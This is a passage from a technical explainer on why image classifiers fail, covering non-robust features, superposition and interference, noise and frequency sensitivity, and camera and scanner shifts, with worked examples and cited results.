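- A useful feature is non-robust if it fails this second test.

Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, with labels +1 and −1. A faint texture makes certain pixels one brightness step lighter than average in cats and one step darker in dogs. The texture predicts the class perfectly, so its usefulness is 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by two steps can reverse it, so its worst-case usefulness is 1 − 2 = −1. If the outline of an ear shifts the same pixels by 20 steps instead of one, the same attack changes the scaled feature by only 2/20 = 0.1. The outline is therefore robust, with a worst-case usefulness of 0.9.

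A classifier can be vulnerable in this way even when it is as accurate as the data allow. Ilyas and colleagues analysed two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ and the same covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier outputs the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If μ is (10, 1) and the two coordinates are independent with standard deviations 10 and 0.5, the classifier's weights are 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/0.25 = 4.

At the centre of the positive class, the score is 0.1 × 10 + 4 × 1 = 5. Lowering the second coordinate by 1.25 reduces the score to zero, although the two class centres are about 20 apart. The second coordinate deserves its large weight because it separates the classes more reliably than the first. The classifier is vulnerable because a change that is small in Euclidean length can be large compared with how much the data vary in that direction.

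### Training on altered datasets

To test whether real networks use non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues changed the training data. They first tried to remove these fragile features, which required a network that doesn't rely on them. Adversarial training produces such a network by attacking the images during training and teaching the network to label the attacked versions correctly.

For each training image, the researchers took a randomly chosen image and changed its pixels until it produced the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of this robust network. The method resembles the imitation attack of Sabour and colleagues, but without the limit on how much the pixels may change. Because the starting image was random, its own features carried no information about the label.

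They then trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks. The network was accurate on unaltered test images and still fairly robust to attack. When they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network's activations, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. Both datasets came from the same procedure, so the difference in robustness must come from which features each dataset preserved.

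Their better-known experiment keeps the fragile features and makes everything visible misleading:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a target class, such as "cat".
2. Attack the image until an ordinary network outputs "cat".
3. Store the attacked image with the label "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

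One version used random targets. The other used a fixed rule, so the target for every dog might be "cat" and the target for every cat "ship". The table gives accuracy on unaltered test images for CIFAR-10 and a restricted version of ImageNet.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
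| Attacked images, targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained information about the target classes that also applies to real photographs. To a person looking at the training set, every label would have seemed wrong.

The scores from the fixed rule are the lowest, but they are the strongest evidence that the network learned from the perturbations. With random targets, an attack might slightly strengthen some visible property of the target class, and the network could learn from that. Gabriel Goh, in a reply cited by Ilyas and colleagues, found that such leakage could produce only a small amount of accuracy. With a fixed rule, the visible content consistently points to the wrong answer. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their shape would call every real dog a "cat". The network still scored 43.7%,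 so it learned a great deal from the perturbations.

### Transfer and the replies

Attacks often transfer, meaning that an image designed to fool one network also fools another. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to networks learning similar non-robust features from similar data. To test this, they trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images, which they had made by attacking a ResNet-50 network. Designs that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by attacks made on ResNet-50. This supports the explanation, but with only five data points.

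Transfer can also be partial. When Sabour and colleagues tried their imitation attacks on other networks, an average of 54% still caused an error, but the wrong answer usually wasn't the guide's class. Shared features could explain why the images fooled more than one network, but the imitation depended on the particular network.

Preetum Nakkiran answered the 2019 paper by constructing attacks that deliberately don't transfer, and found that a network couldn't learn to classify ordinary images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such attacks exist. They claim that non-robust features are enough to make networks vulnerable, which can be true even if some attacks don't use them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks that don't use these features "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

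An investigator can use the same experiment to look for the cause of an unexplained attack. They train a second network on many attacked images, each labelled with the class the attack targeted, to test whether the perturbations contain features that generalise. The result applies to the attacks as a group, so some of them could still be bugs even if the second network's accuracy is well above chance.

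In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested non-robust features under self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from images without labels, for instance by filling in missing patches. Non-robust features that helped an ordinary classifier were much less useful there, while robust features carried over better. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts that suit one method of training. They also found that networks trained only on robust features were still largely vulnerable to a stronger set of attacks.

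The first finding doesn't contradict the mislabelling experiment, because a feature can mislead a classifier without being useful for anything else. The second is a more serious problem for the fragile-features explanation, because if removing those features from the data doesn't produce a reliably robust network, they can't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

### How overlapping features produce an error

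Interference could fill part of that gap, because it can make a network vulnerable even when every feature in the data is robust. Suppose a layer represents several features, where feature i has strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length one. The activation vector is the sum

h = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ

The readout of feature j is the dot product of h with vⱼ. Since vⱼ · vⱼ = 1, the feature's own term is simply aⱼ, and the other terms depend on how much their directions overlap with vⱼ:

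vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum on the right is the interference, which is usually small on ordinary inputs. An attacker can choose a combination of features that makes the terms add up to a large total.

Suppose a network has three inputs, one for each class, and the correct answer is the class with the largest input. The network has to represent the inputs in a layer with only two dimensions, using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8). For the input (1, 0.8, 0), the activation vector is (1, 0.8). The scores for the three classes are 1, 0.8 and 0.04, so the network correctly chooses class 1.

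Now an attacker raises the third input from 0 to 0.15 without changing the first two, which are the evidence for classes 1 and 2. This adds 0.15 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−0.09, 0.12) to the activations, which become (0.91, 0.92). The first two scores are now 0.91 and 0.92, so the network chooses class 2. The first input is still 1, the largest of the three, so the correct answer is still class 1.

With three dimensions, each class could have a direction at right angles to the others. The same change would then give scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.15, and the answer would be correct.

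Stevinson and colleagues derived the best attack on a linear network of this kind. Let W be the matrix that turns inputs into activations, and let w₁ and w₂ be the directions that the network uses to score classes 1 and 2. The perturbation of a given Euclidean length that most favours class 2 over class 1 is

δ ∝ Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁)

In the example, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the three input directions are −1, 1 and 1.4, so the best attack lowers the first input, raises the second, and raises the supposedly irrelevant third input most. A perturbation of length just over 0.10 is enough, compared with about 0.14 for an attack on the third input alone.

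The panda's missing ear could have a similar explanation. A person can still see a large black ear in the attacked photograph, so the attack didn't remove it from the image. The attack may have activated other features whose directions overlap negatively with the ear feature's, just as the third input lowered the score for class 1. But the network may also have been recognising ears partly by a fragile texture, and we can't distinguish between the two explanations by inspection alone.

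### Tests of the interference account

Stevinson and colleagues built a larger version of this example to control how many classes shared each dimension. They compared the attacks that projected gradient descent found with the formula's predictions. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions scored 0.

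This close match is weaker evidence than it may seem. In a linear network, Wᵀ(w₂ − w₁) is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so an attack that follows gradients should find that direction whether or not any features overlap. For 90 classes, two attacks that don't use exact gradients matched the formula less closely, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.55.

Changing the amount of superposition is a better test. With a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack was 98.7% for two classes, 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. With a five-dimensional layer, it fell from 92.0% with one class per dimension to 33.5% with four per dimension. These figures also count errors the network makes without an attack. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change that altered the network's answer altered the correct answer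 too.

The account could also explain why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, so the best attack is the same. Stevinson and colleagues varied how strongly the inputs were correlated, which determined how similar the arrangements of directions were in networks trained from different random starting points. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements varied widely and only 5% of attacks transferred. The rate rose to 33% when inputs came in linked pairs, and to 98% when a single pattern governed all of them and the arrangements were nearly identical.

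This helps reconcile Nakkiran's result with the earlier evidence. A network whose features overlap in an unusual way could have weaknesses that no other network shares. Attacks on those weaknesses wouldn't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them would learn little.

For photographs, Stevinson and colleagues used vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. They inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores and, for each attack, calculated two numbers for every class c. The first, w_c · (w_t − w_s), depends only on the network's weights and measures how much the direction for class c overlaps with the direction from the original class s to the target class t. The second measures how far the attack's pixel changes push the image towards class c. If interference shapes the attack, the two numbers should correlate across classes.

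They left out the original and target classes, which any successful attack must affect. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255.

| Dimensions in the narrow layer | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Correlation between the lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

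When ten classes shared two dimensions, attacks also changed the scores of many classes they weren't aimed at. One attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The correlation fell as the layer widened. It fell similarly in ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33, while clean accuracy stayed between 94.5% and 97.2%, so poor accuracy in the narrow networks doesn't explain the fall.

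Widening the layer reduced the overlap between class directions and changed the form of the attacks, but didn't make them less successful. The attack succeeded on about 80% of correctly classified images when the layer had two dimensions and about 85% when it had ten. Interference in earlier layers could still have contributed to the attacks' success, because the experiment didn't remove it.

If the class directions are nearly at right angles to each other, the numbers in the first list are all close to zero for the remaining classes, so the second list has little to correlate with. A low correlation therefore shows that there is little interference in the narrow layer, but it does not measure how easily an attack succeeds.

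A layer can become crowded even if it wasn't designed to be narrow. Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, in networks without the added layer. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They claim that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but explicitly do not claim that it is necessary.

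### Adversarial training and superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make the bolder claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them, so an attack succeeds by increasing the reconstruction error. Making features rarer tends to make a network represent more of them, so they trained 30 networks and varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten.

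Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing how rare the features are also changes the test data, so superposition may not be the only cause of the differences in vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should bias the result against their finding, because fewer active features give an attacker fewer ways to attack.

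The relationship also held in the other direction, since adversarial training made the toy networks more robust and reduced their superposition. In one pair of networks, the average interference between features was about twice as high without adversarial training as with it. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict, so something else, perhaps the arrangement of the features, must also affect robustness.

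The evidence from real image classifiers is indirect, because nobody can set the amount of superposition in one. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ResNet18 networks that had undergone different amounts of adversarial training. For the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis treat this as a sign of less superposition and write that they know of no other explanation.

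Under the non-robust account, adversarial training may make a network discard fragile features. An autoencoder would then have fewer features to reconstruct, so its error could fall even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before.

They also counted how many autoencoder features were active on clean and attacked images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351 under projected gradient descent, as expected from interference, but only to 128 under a simpler attack that takes one gradient step. The autoencoders may also use more features for any unusual input, so random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

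Gorton and Lewis list 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels for the four stages of ResNet-18, but those are the widths of ResNet-50. The stages of ResNet-18 have 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels. Stevinson and colleagues also give the final width as 512 for ResNet-18 and 2,048 for ResNet-50. Either Gorton and Lewis described the network incorrectly or their experiment used a different one.

The difference affects how to read the counts. Each autoencoder had eight times as many features as its layer had channels, so the last autoencoder had either 4,096 or 16,384 features. The 351 active features would be 8.6% of the smaller number but 2.1% of the larger. The comparison between networks could still hold even if the description is wrong, but anyone repeating the experiment should check the widths first.

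### What each account predicts

The theoretical examples show that fragile features and interfering features can each cause adversarial examples alone. In the Gaussian example, there are as many dimensions as coordinates, so nothing overlaps, yet a small change to the input makes the classifier err. In the three-class example, every input is real evidence for its class and none is more fragile than the others, yet the overlap produces an error. For a real network, the question is how much each cause contributes.

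Gorton and Lewis cite Engstrom and colleagues' *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) for the finding that adversarially trained networks are much easier to interpret, with neurons that match concepts people understand. Gorton and Lewis attribute this to reduced superposition, since each neuron can represent one thing when fewer features share a layer.

The non-robust account predicts the same result for a different reason. If the network stops using faint textures, more of what remains will be visible to people. Ilyas and colleagues derived how this happens in their Gaussian model. Adversarial training leaves the class centres where they are but makes the classifier act as if the data were more spread out. A coordinate with variance s gets the new variance

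s′ = s/2 + 1/λ + √(s/λ + s²/4)

where λ becomes smaller as the attacker's budget grows. In the earlier example, with λ = 1, the variances of 100 and 0.25 become about 102 and 1.64. The weight on the first coordinate barely changes, but the weight on the fragile second one falls from 4 to 0.61. The smallest change that defeats the classifier at the class centre rises from 1.25 to about 2.6, while accuracy on unaltered data falls from 98.7% to about 94%.

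Both accounts therefore predict clearer neurons and some loss of accuracy, so neither result can distinguish them. Their other predictions differ more clearly.

| In an adversarially trained network | If fragile features are the cause | If interference is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons are easier to interpret | Expected, because the remaining features are more visible | Expected, because fewer features share each neuron |
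| Accuracy on clean images falls | Expected, because the network gives up useful information | Expected, because the layer represents fewer features |
| A faint texture that predicts the class | The network gives it little weight | The network can keep using it if its direction doesn't overlap with others |
| A wider layer | Recovers little of the lost accuracy | Recovers more of it, because features have more room |

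Stevinson and colleagues make the disagreement over textures explicit by arguing that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on how it overlaps with other features. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's fragility by how far a permitted change to the image can move it, regardless of how a particular network arranges its features.

An investigator could test this by adding a faint texture to the training images of one class and training networks of several widths, with and without adversarial training. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, would show whether each network still represents the texture. Reversing the texture in the test images would show whether the network uses it. Wider networks tend to be more accurate anyway, so a gain from widening would support interference only if it were larger in the adversarially trained networks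 than in the ordinary ones.

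## Testing whether noise explains the failure

Noise is the remaining candidate cause, but researchers use the word for at least four things: random errors that a sensor adds to the pixels, reliance on high spatial frequencies (fine detail that people barely notice), small input errors that grow through the layers, and wrong labels in the training data. Evidence for one does little to confirm or rule out the others.

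| Claim | Observation that supports it | Observation that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor adds random errors | Repeated photographs of one scene get different answers, and averaging the photographs restores the right one | Every repeat gets the same wrong answer |
| The network relies on high frequencies | Changing fine detail alters the answer far more often than an equally large change to broad patterns | Both changes alter the answer equally often |
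| Small errors grow through the layers | Relative displacement rises with depth, and undoing the change in an early layer corrects the answer | Displacement stays small until the output |
| Training labels were wrong | Correcting the labels and retraining removes the errors | The errors remain after retraining |

Averaging works as a test because random errors partly cancel. Averaging 16 photographs reduces the random noise to a quarter of that in one photograph, but it doesn't reduce the effect of a fixed fault, such as a scratched lens.

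An investigator can test for label errors by finding the training images whose activations are nearest to those of each failing image and asking an expert to check their labels. The investigator then retrains the network on the corrected labels, and retrains a second network on the original labels because retraining alone changes some answers by chance. If retraining fixes 40 of 100 failures with the corrected labels and 15 with the original ones, label errors account for about 25. Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than scattered ones because a network can learn them as a rule, for example if one clinic always labelled disease A as B.

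### From errors under noise to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that random noise and deliberate attacks are closely connected problems. If a network makes even occasional errors under heavy random noise, an adversarial example probably lies very close to the clean image. The two problems seem separate because noise of the same size as an attack usually does almost nothing.

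Their argument starts with a correctly classified image and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to each of its n numbers. Assume that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, however large n is. The error rate μ is therefore

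μ = Φ(−d/s), which gives d = −s · Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. If s = 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and the error rate is 1%, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance to the nearest error, d, is about 0.23. The noise has a typical Euclidean length of s√n = 0.1 × 388, or about 39, so the nearest error is roughly 167 times closer than a typical noisy image. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 would alter each number by about 0.15 of a brightness step (1/255 of the scale), whereas the noise typically alters each by about 25 steps.

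The same formula explains why the noise in the matched-noise control looks harmless. Random noise with a length of 0.23 has a standard deviation of 0.0006 per number, so it would need to land 388 standard deviations from its average to cross the boundary. Because this account predicts the same result as the control found, the control can't rule it out.

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several classifiers of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the formula's prediction. In one case, they added noise with s = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda, and the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest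 such error is at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189.

This result explains why such a tiny change is enough, but not what determines the boundary's position. A fragile texture or an overlap between features could determine it. In either case, the network would make errors both under heavy noise and under attack.

Measuring accuracy under noise is an easy way to check a supposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that had only stopped attackers from following the gradient, without moving the errors further from the inputs. None of them improved accuracy under Gaussian noise. One was Liao and colleagues' denoiser, which had therefore worked only against attackers who didn't adapt to it.

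### Where the boundary isn't flat

The assumption of a flat boundary may not hold for the panda photograph. A different attack found an error at a distance of only 0.024 from the image, where the network labeled it "indri", a kind of lemur. A flat boundary at that distance would put about 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Either the network labeled many of those copies "indri", or the boundary curves away from the image.

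The boundary can also curve the other way, as in a hypothetical network that is right everywhere inside a sphere around the clean 224 by 224 image and wrong everywhere outside it. With s = 0.1 and a radius of 38.96, the error rate is 1%, but the nearest adversarial example is 38.96 away from the clean image.

A typical *noisy* image in that example is still only about 0.16 from an error. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, whatever the shape of the boundary, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most −s · Φ⁻¹(μ), or 0.23 here. The inequality guarantees adversarial examples near most noisy images, but the claim about clean images still depends on the boundary being roughly flat.

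Adversarial training can break that assumption. In an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the nearest errors were further away than the formula predicted. An adversarially trained digit classifier deviated more from the formula. It resisted small changes, but its accuracy under noise with s = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It had apparently learned to round each pixel to black or white, which erases a small change but can turn a large one into a completely wrong pixel.

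An investigator can apply the formula to a single failing image by adding noise at several levels and finding the level at which the network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. A thousand copies would produce only about ten errors at that level, so several thousand give a more reliable estimate. If an attack finds an error much closer to the image than the formula predicts, the boundary is unusually close in a few directions, and those directions are the ones to study.

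### Sensitivity by frequency

Gaussian noise disturbs all spatial frequencies equally, so it doesn't show whether a network depends on some more than others. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. The low frequencies are broad changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and the high frequencies are fine detail, such as fur or film grain. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested one wave at a time:

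1. Choose a frequency (i, j) and make a pattern Uᵢⱼ that contains only that wave, scaled to a Euclidean length of one.
2. Add it to every test image with a fixed strength v and a random sign: x′ = x ± vUᵢⱼ.
3. Record the error rate.
4. Repeat for every frequency and plot the results as a grid, called a Fourier heat map.

The procedure also works on hidden layers. In step 3, the investigator records the average distance ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖ at a chosen layer instead of the error rate. The resulting map shows which waves that layer amplifies.

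On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network was highly sensitive to every frequency except the lowest. Training on noisy images or adversarial examples made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies but slightly more sensitive to the lowest. The same trade-off appeared with realistic image damage. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five severity levels for each kind of damage.

| Training | Clean images | Shot noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Reduced contrast |
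|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96% | 68% | 73% | 90% | 82% |
| With Gaussian noise | 94% | 92% | 79% | 72% | 57% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 83% | 82% | 73% | 77% |
| AutoAugment | 97% | 78% | 88% | 95% | 95% |

Shot noise, the grain that appears in low light, contains a lot of high-frequency change, while fog and reduced contrast mostly change low frequencies. AutoAugment alters the training images with a varied mix of transformations. Yin and colleagues removed brightness and contrast changes from the mix to keep the test fair. AutoAugment still largely avoided the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog, so improving robustness to noise doesn't have to reduce robustness to fog.

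Frequency alone doesn't fully predict whether training on noise will help. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength at each frequency as fog and trained a network on it. The network became less sensitive to individual low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies fairly safely, but not low ones, because low frequencies contain most of the information in natural images.

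The other method is to filter out a band of frequencies and measure how well the network still classifies images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered photographs. Classifiers given only low frequencies were still more than 30% accurate, though the photographs looked like blobs of colour. Those given only high frequencies reached 50%, on photographs that were almost invisible to people. Fine detail therefore carries information about the class, as the non-robust features account requires. Filtering also makes an image unfamiliar, so someone testing an existing network should apply the same filter to images it classifies correctly and see how many it then misclassifies.

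When Yin and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, the changes were spread evenly over all frequencies, while against an adversarially trained network they were mostly low-frequency. Blurring or compression would therefore not reliably stop attacks. The ordinary network was sensitive to changes at almost all frequencies, so an attacker who can't use fine detail can use broader patterns.

Heat maps take thousands of tests. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) instead splits the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels into frequencies. Image classifiers were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, but which ones depended on the dataset, training method and network design. An investigator therefore has to measure the network that failed rather than rely on results from another. The gradient describes only the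 effect of very small changes, so heat maps are still worth making at the noise strength that matters in use.

### Frequency shortcuts

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. Their search divides the frequencies into large blocks, tries many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and keeps the selections that let the network classify best. It then repeats this with smaller blocks inside the best selections. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remain (0.6⁶ = 0.047).

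Wang and colleagues say that a class has a frequency shortcut if the network still recognises most of its images from that 5%. They found such classes in both convolutional networks and transformers. The most extreme was "window screen", for which an 18-layer network recognised 66% of the full photographs but 94% of the filtered ones, so the content that the filter removed had been causing errors.

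Classes with these shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on newly collected photographs, on images with noise or blur, and under a single-step attack. They had lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and other renditions, which keep an object's shape but change its texture. An investigator who attributes a failure to reliance on a narrow set of frequencies therefore also has to show that the new images have lost or changed those frequencies.

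The result under adversarial attack is weaker than it looks. The attack took only one gradient step, and a stronger one might have changed the textures. The result also compares different classes, and those with a distinctive texture may simply be easier to recognise.

### Noise in the activations

Random noise in the pixels scatters a neuron's activations and can also shift their average. For example, a ReLU neuron whose total input is −0.1 has an activation of 0. If noise raises or lowers that total by 0.5 with equal probability, the activation becomes either 0.4 or 0, so its average rises to 0.2 even though the noise averages zero.

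*Coloring the Black Box* (2019) may show a systematic drift of this kind. Pardo, Gutiérrez-Gutiérrez and colleagues trained a second network to compress all of a digit classifier's hidden activations into two numbers, which they used to plot 200 noisy copies of a handwritten 1 as points on a map. As the noise grew stronger, the points moved away from their original position, and the classifier tended to mistake the digit for a 2 or a 4. A version of the classifier trained on noisy images responded much more steadily. The demonstration uses only one digit, and distances measured in the full layers would be better evidence than positions on a map.

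Attacks can produce activations that look noisy but are not random. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the activations that clean and attacked photographs produced in the middle layers of a 50-layer network. They displayed single channels as images, with bright areas showing high activation. These areas mostly covered the object in clean photographs but were also scattered over the background in attacked ones. In one example, the network labelled a digital clock "space heater". Xie and colleagues proposed that such false activations grow from layer to layer until they overwhelm the true ones.

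To reduce them, they added denoising blocks to a 152-layer network. For each position i in the grid, the most successful version computes a weighted average of the activations xⱼ at all positions:

yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

The weight f is larger for positions with similar activations, and C makes the weights add up to one. The averaging removes isolated false activations but keeps patterns that occur in many places. The block then mixes the channels and adds the result to the original activations to preserve useful detail.

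Xie and colleagues used adversarial training on networks with and without these blocks. The blocks raised accuracy from 52.5% to 55.7% under a 10-step attack and from 39.2% to 42.6% under a 2,000-step attack. Most of the improvement over the previous best 10-step result, 27.9%, came from better adversarial training, since the network without denoising already reached 52.5%. Blocks without the averaging step did worse than every version with it, including versions with the same number of weights, so the averaging itself contributed.

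In networks trained only on clean images, the blocks changed clean accuracy by no more than about 0.2 points. This fits the idea that the blocks suppress something specific to attacks, but it doesn't establish that they suppress noise. Averaging over positions would also weaken a fragile texture or interference that activated a channel in scattered places. Xie and colleagues say they couldn't reliably measure the amount of feature noise across networks, partly because adding a block changes the scale of all the activations.

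The later paper *First line of defense* (2024) tries to stop the disturbance sooner by changing only the first layer. It uses more and larger filters and adds a step that keeps the maximum activation in each neighbourhood. The paper reports less noise in the later activations and better accuracy under attack than other designs intended to be robust without special training. These results don't directly compare the design with denoising blocks in an adversarially trained network, so it is a simpler alternative but not yet a proven replacement.

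### Changes of camera, scanner, compression and lighting

In the field, compression can cause a failure that an investigator could easily blame on noise. Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on noisy images and tested it with strong Gaussian noise. It scored 57% when their software added the noise directly, but 10% on a benchmark's published files, which had been JPEG-compressed after the same kind of noise was added. People could hardly see the difference between the two versions. Anyone running the noise tests above should therefore save the images without lossy compression, and also test the laboratory images after compressing them exactly as the field system does.

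In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined how such changes appear in the activations. They studied 47 encoders, networks that turn an image into an activation vector for other programs to use. They trained a linear probe on each encoder's activations to identify how software had processed the photograph. For encoders trained to match images with captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP, the best probes identified which of six levels of JPEG compression had been used more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing.

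The activations also contained traces of the camera. Ramos and colleagues masked 95% of each photograph to hide its subject, and probes on every caption-trained encoder still identified the camera's maker over 20% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing among the nine makers. In unmasked photographs, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours in one version of CLIP came from the same type of camera (smartphone or non-smartphone). This could be partly because people photograph different things with their phones.

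To keep the subject the same across cameras, researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera. They then tested whether each encoder could match a photograph to the other camera's photograph of the same subject. Some encoders succeeded almost every time when the wrong options came from a different type of camera than the query, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type. The camera therefore affected which images these encoders treated as similar, in addition to being information that a probe could extract.

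A further test suggests that compression did its damage by acting as a misleading feature, not by hiding detail. Ramos and colleagues classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours in the activations. Accuracy fell only slightly when all the reference images had one compression level and the test image had another. It changed much more when images of the wrong classes shared the test image's compression level and images of the right class didn't. This links the failure to shortcuts more than to noise. Encoders trained with stronger random changes to their images showed weaker traces, though Ramos and colleagues say they can't identify the cause for certain.

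Medical scanners allow a cleaner comparison than ordinary field photographs, because a laboratory can put the same slide through two machines. *SCORPION* (2025) describes 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines and aligned, so every image has an exact counterpart. The investigator can then calculate the displacement Δ between the two activation vectors of each sample and ask how much of it all the samples share:

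shared fraction = ‖average of Δ‖² / average of ‖Δ‖²

For displacements of (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0). Its squared length is 9 and the average squared length of the displacements is 10, so the fraction is 9/10. If the displacements were random and averaged zero, they would mostly cancel, and the fraction for 480 samples would be about 1/480, or 0.2%. A high fraction indicates a systematic change, but random pixel noise can also shift average activations, as the ReLU example showed. Scanning some slides twice on the same machine measures how much of the displacement is random.

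The evidence so far points to a systematic change. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) examined large networks trained on tissue images and found that the activations from different scanners formed clouds of similar shape in different places, as if each scanner had added its own constant vector. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) cites a controlled study in which researchers scanned identical slides on different devices. The networks ranked the patients about equally well across devices, but the probabilities they assigned changed. Such an offset would explain this result.

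If a scanner adds the same vector Δ to every image's activations, the output of a linear readout with weights w changes by w · Δ for every patient. The ranking of patients stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. But if the output is in log-odds and rises by 1, a patient's predicted probability of cancer could go from 40% to 64%, which could cross the threshold for treatment. An investigator should therefore also check the probabilities, or the errors at the threshold the clinic uses.

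One remedy is to subtract the scanner's effect from the activations. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, estimated that effect using other regions of the same slide. Subtracting it reduced the average distance between different scanners' activations by 16.3% to 38.5%, so most of the distance remained. Bringing the activations closer together also doesn't guarantee more accurate diagnoses.

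*Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) measured how removing scanner differences from activations affects classification. In the activations of blood-cell images, the researchers found the three directions that best separated the scanners. They subtracted each vector's component along these directions, then retrained a linear probe. Its F1 score rose by an average of 0.063 on scanners it hadn't seen and did not fall on the original scanner. The probes had therefore relied partly on properties of the scanner.

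The gain was 0.129 for a version of CLIP, but only 0.01 to 0.05 for DinoBloom, an encoder designed for blood cells. How easily a probe could identify the scanner from an encoder's activations also didn't explain which encoders held up best on new scanners. A probe that identifies the scanner perfectly is a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't show that the scanner caused the errors.

For a change in lighting, the frequency tests matter most, because dim or hazy light mainly alters low frequencies. Adding noise to the training images, a common remedy for poor field photographs, can greatly reduce accuracy here. In Ford and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network correctly classified 85.7% of images with the most severe loss of contrast, compared with 19.4% for a network trained with Gaussian noise. Before retraining, the investigator should photograph a few of the same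 objects under laboratory and field lighting with one camera to check whether the light alone reproduces the errors.

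## Tracing a lab-to-field failure to the features the network used

When a crop-disease classifier moves from laboratory photographs to field photographs, the camera, lighting, background, angle, number of leaves in view and stage of the disease all change. To explain the failure, an investigator has to find out which of these the network was using to identify the disease.

### How far accuracy falls

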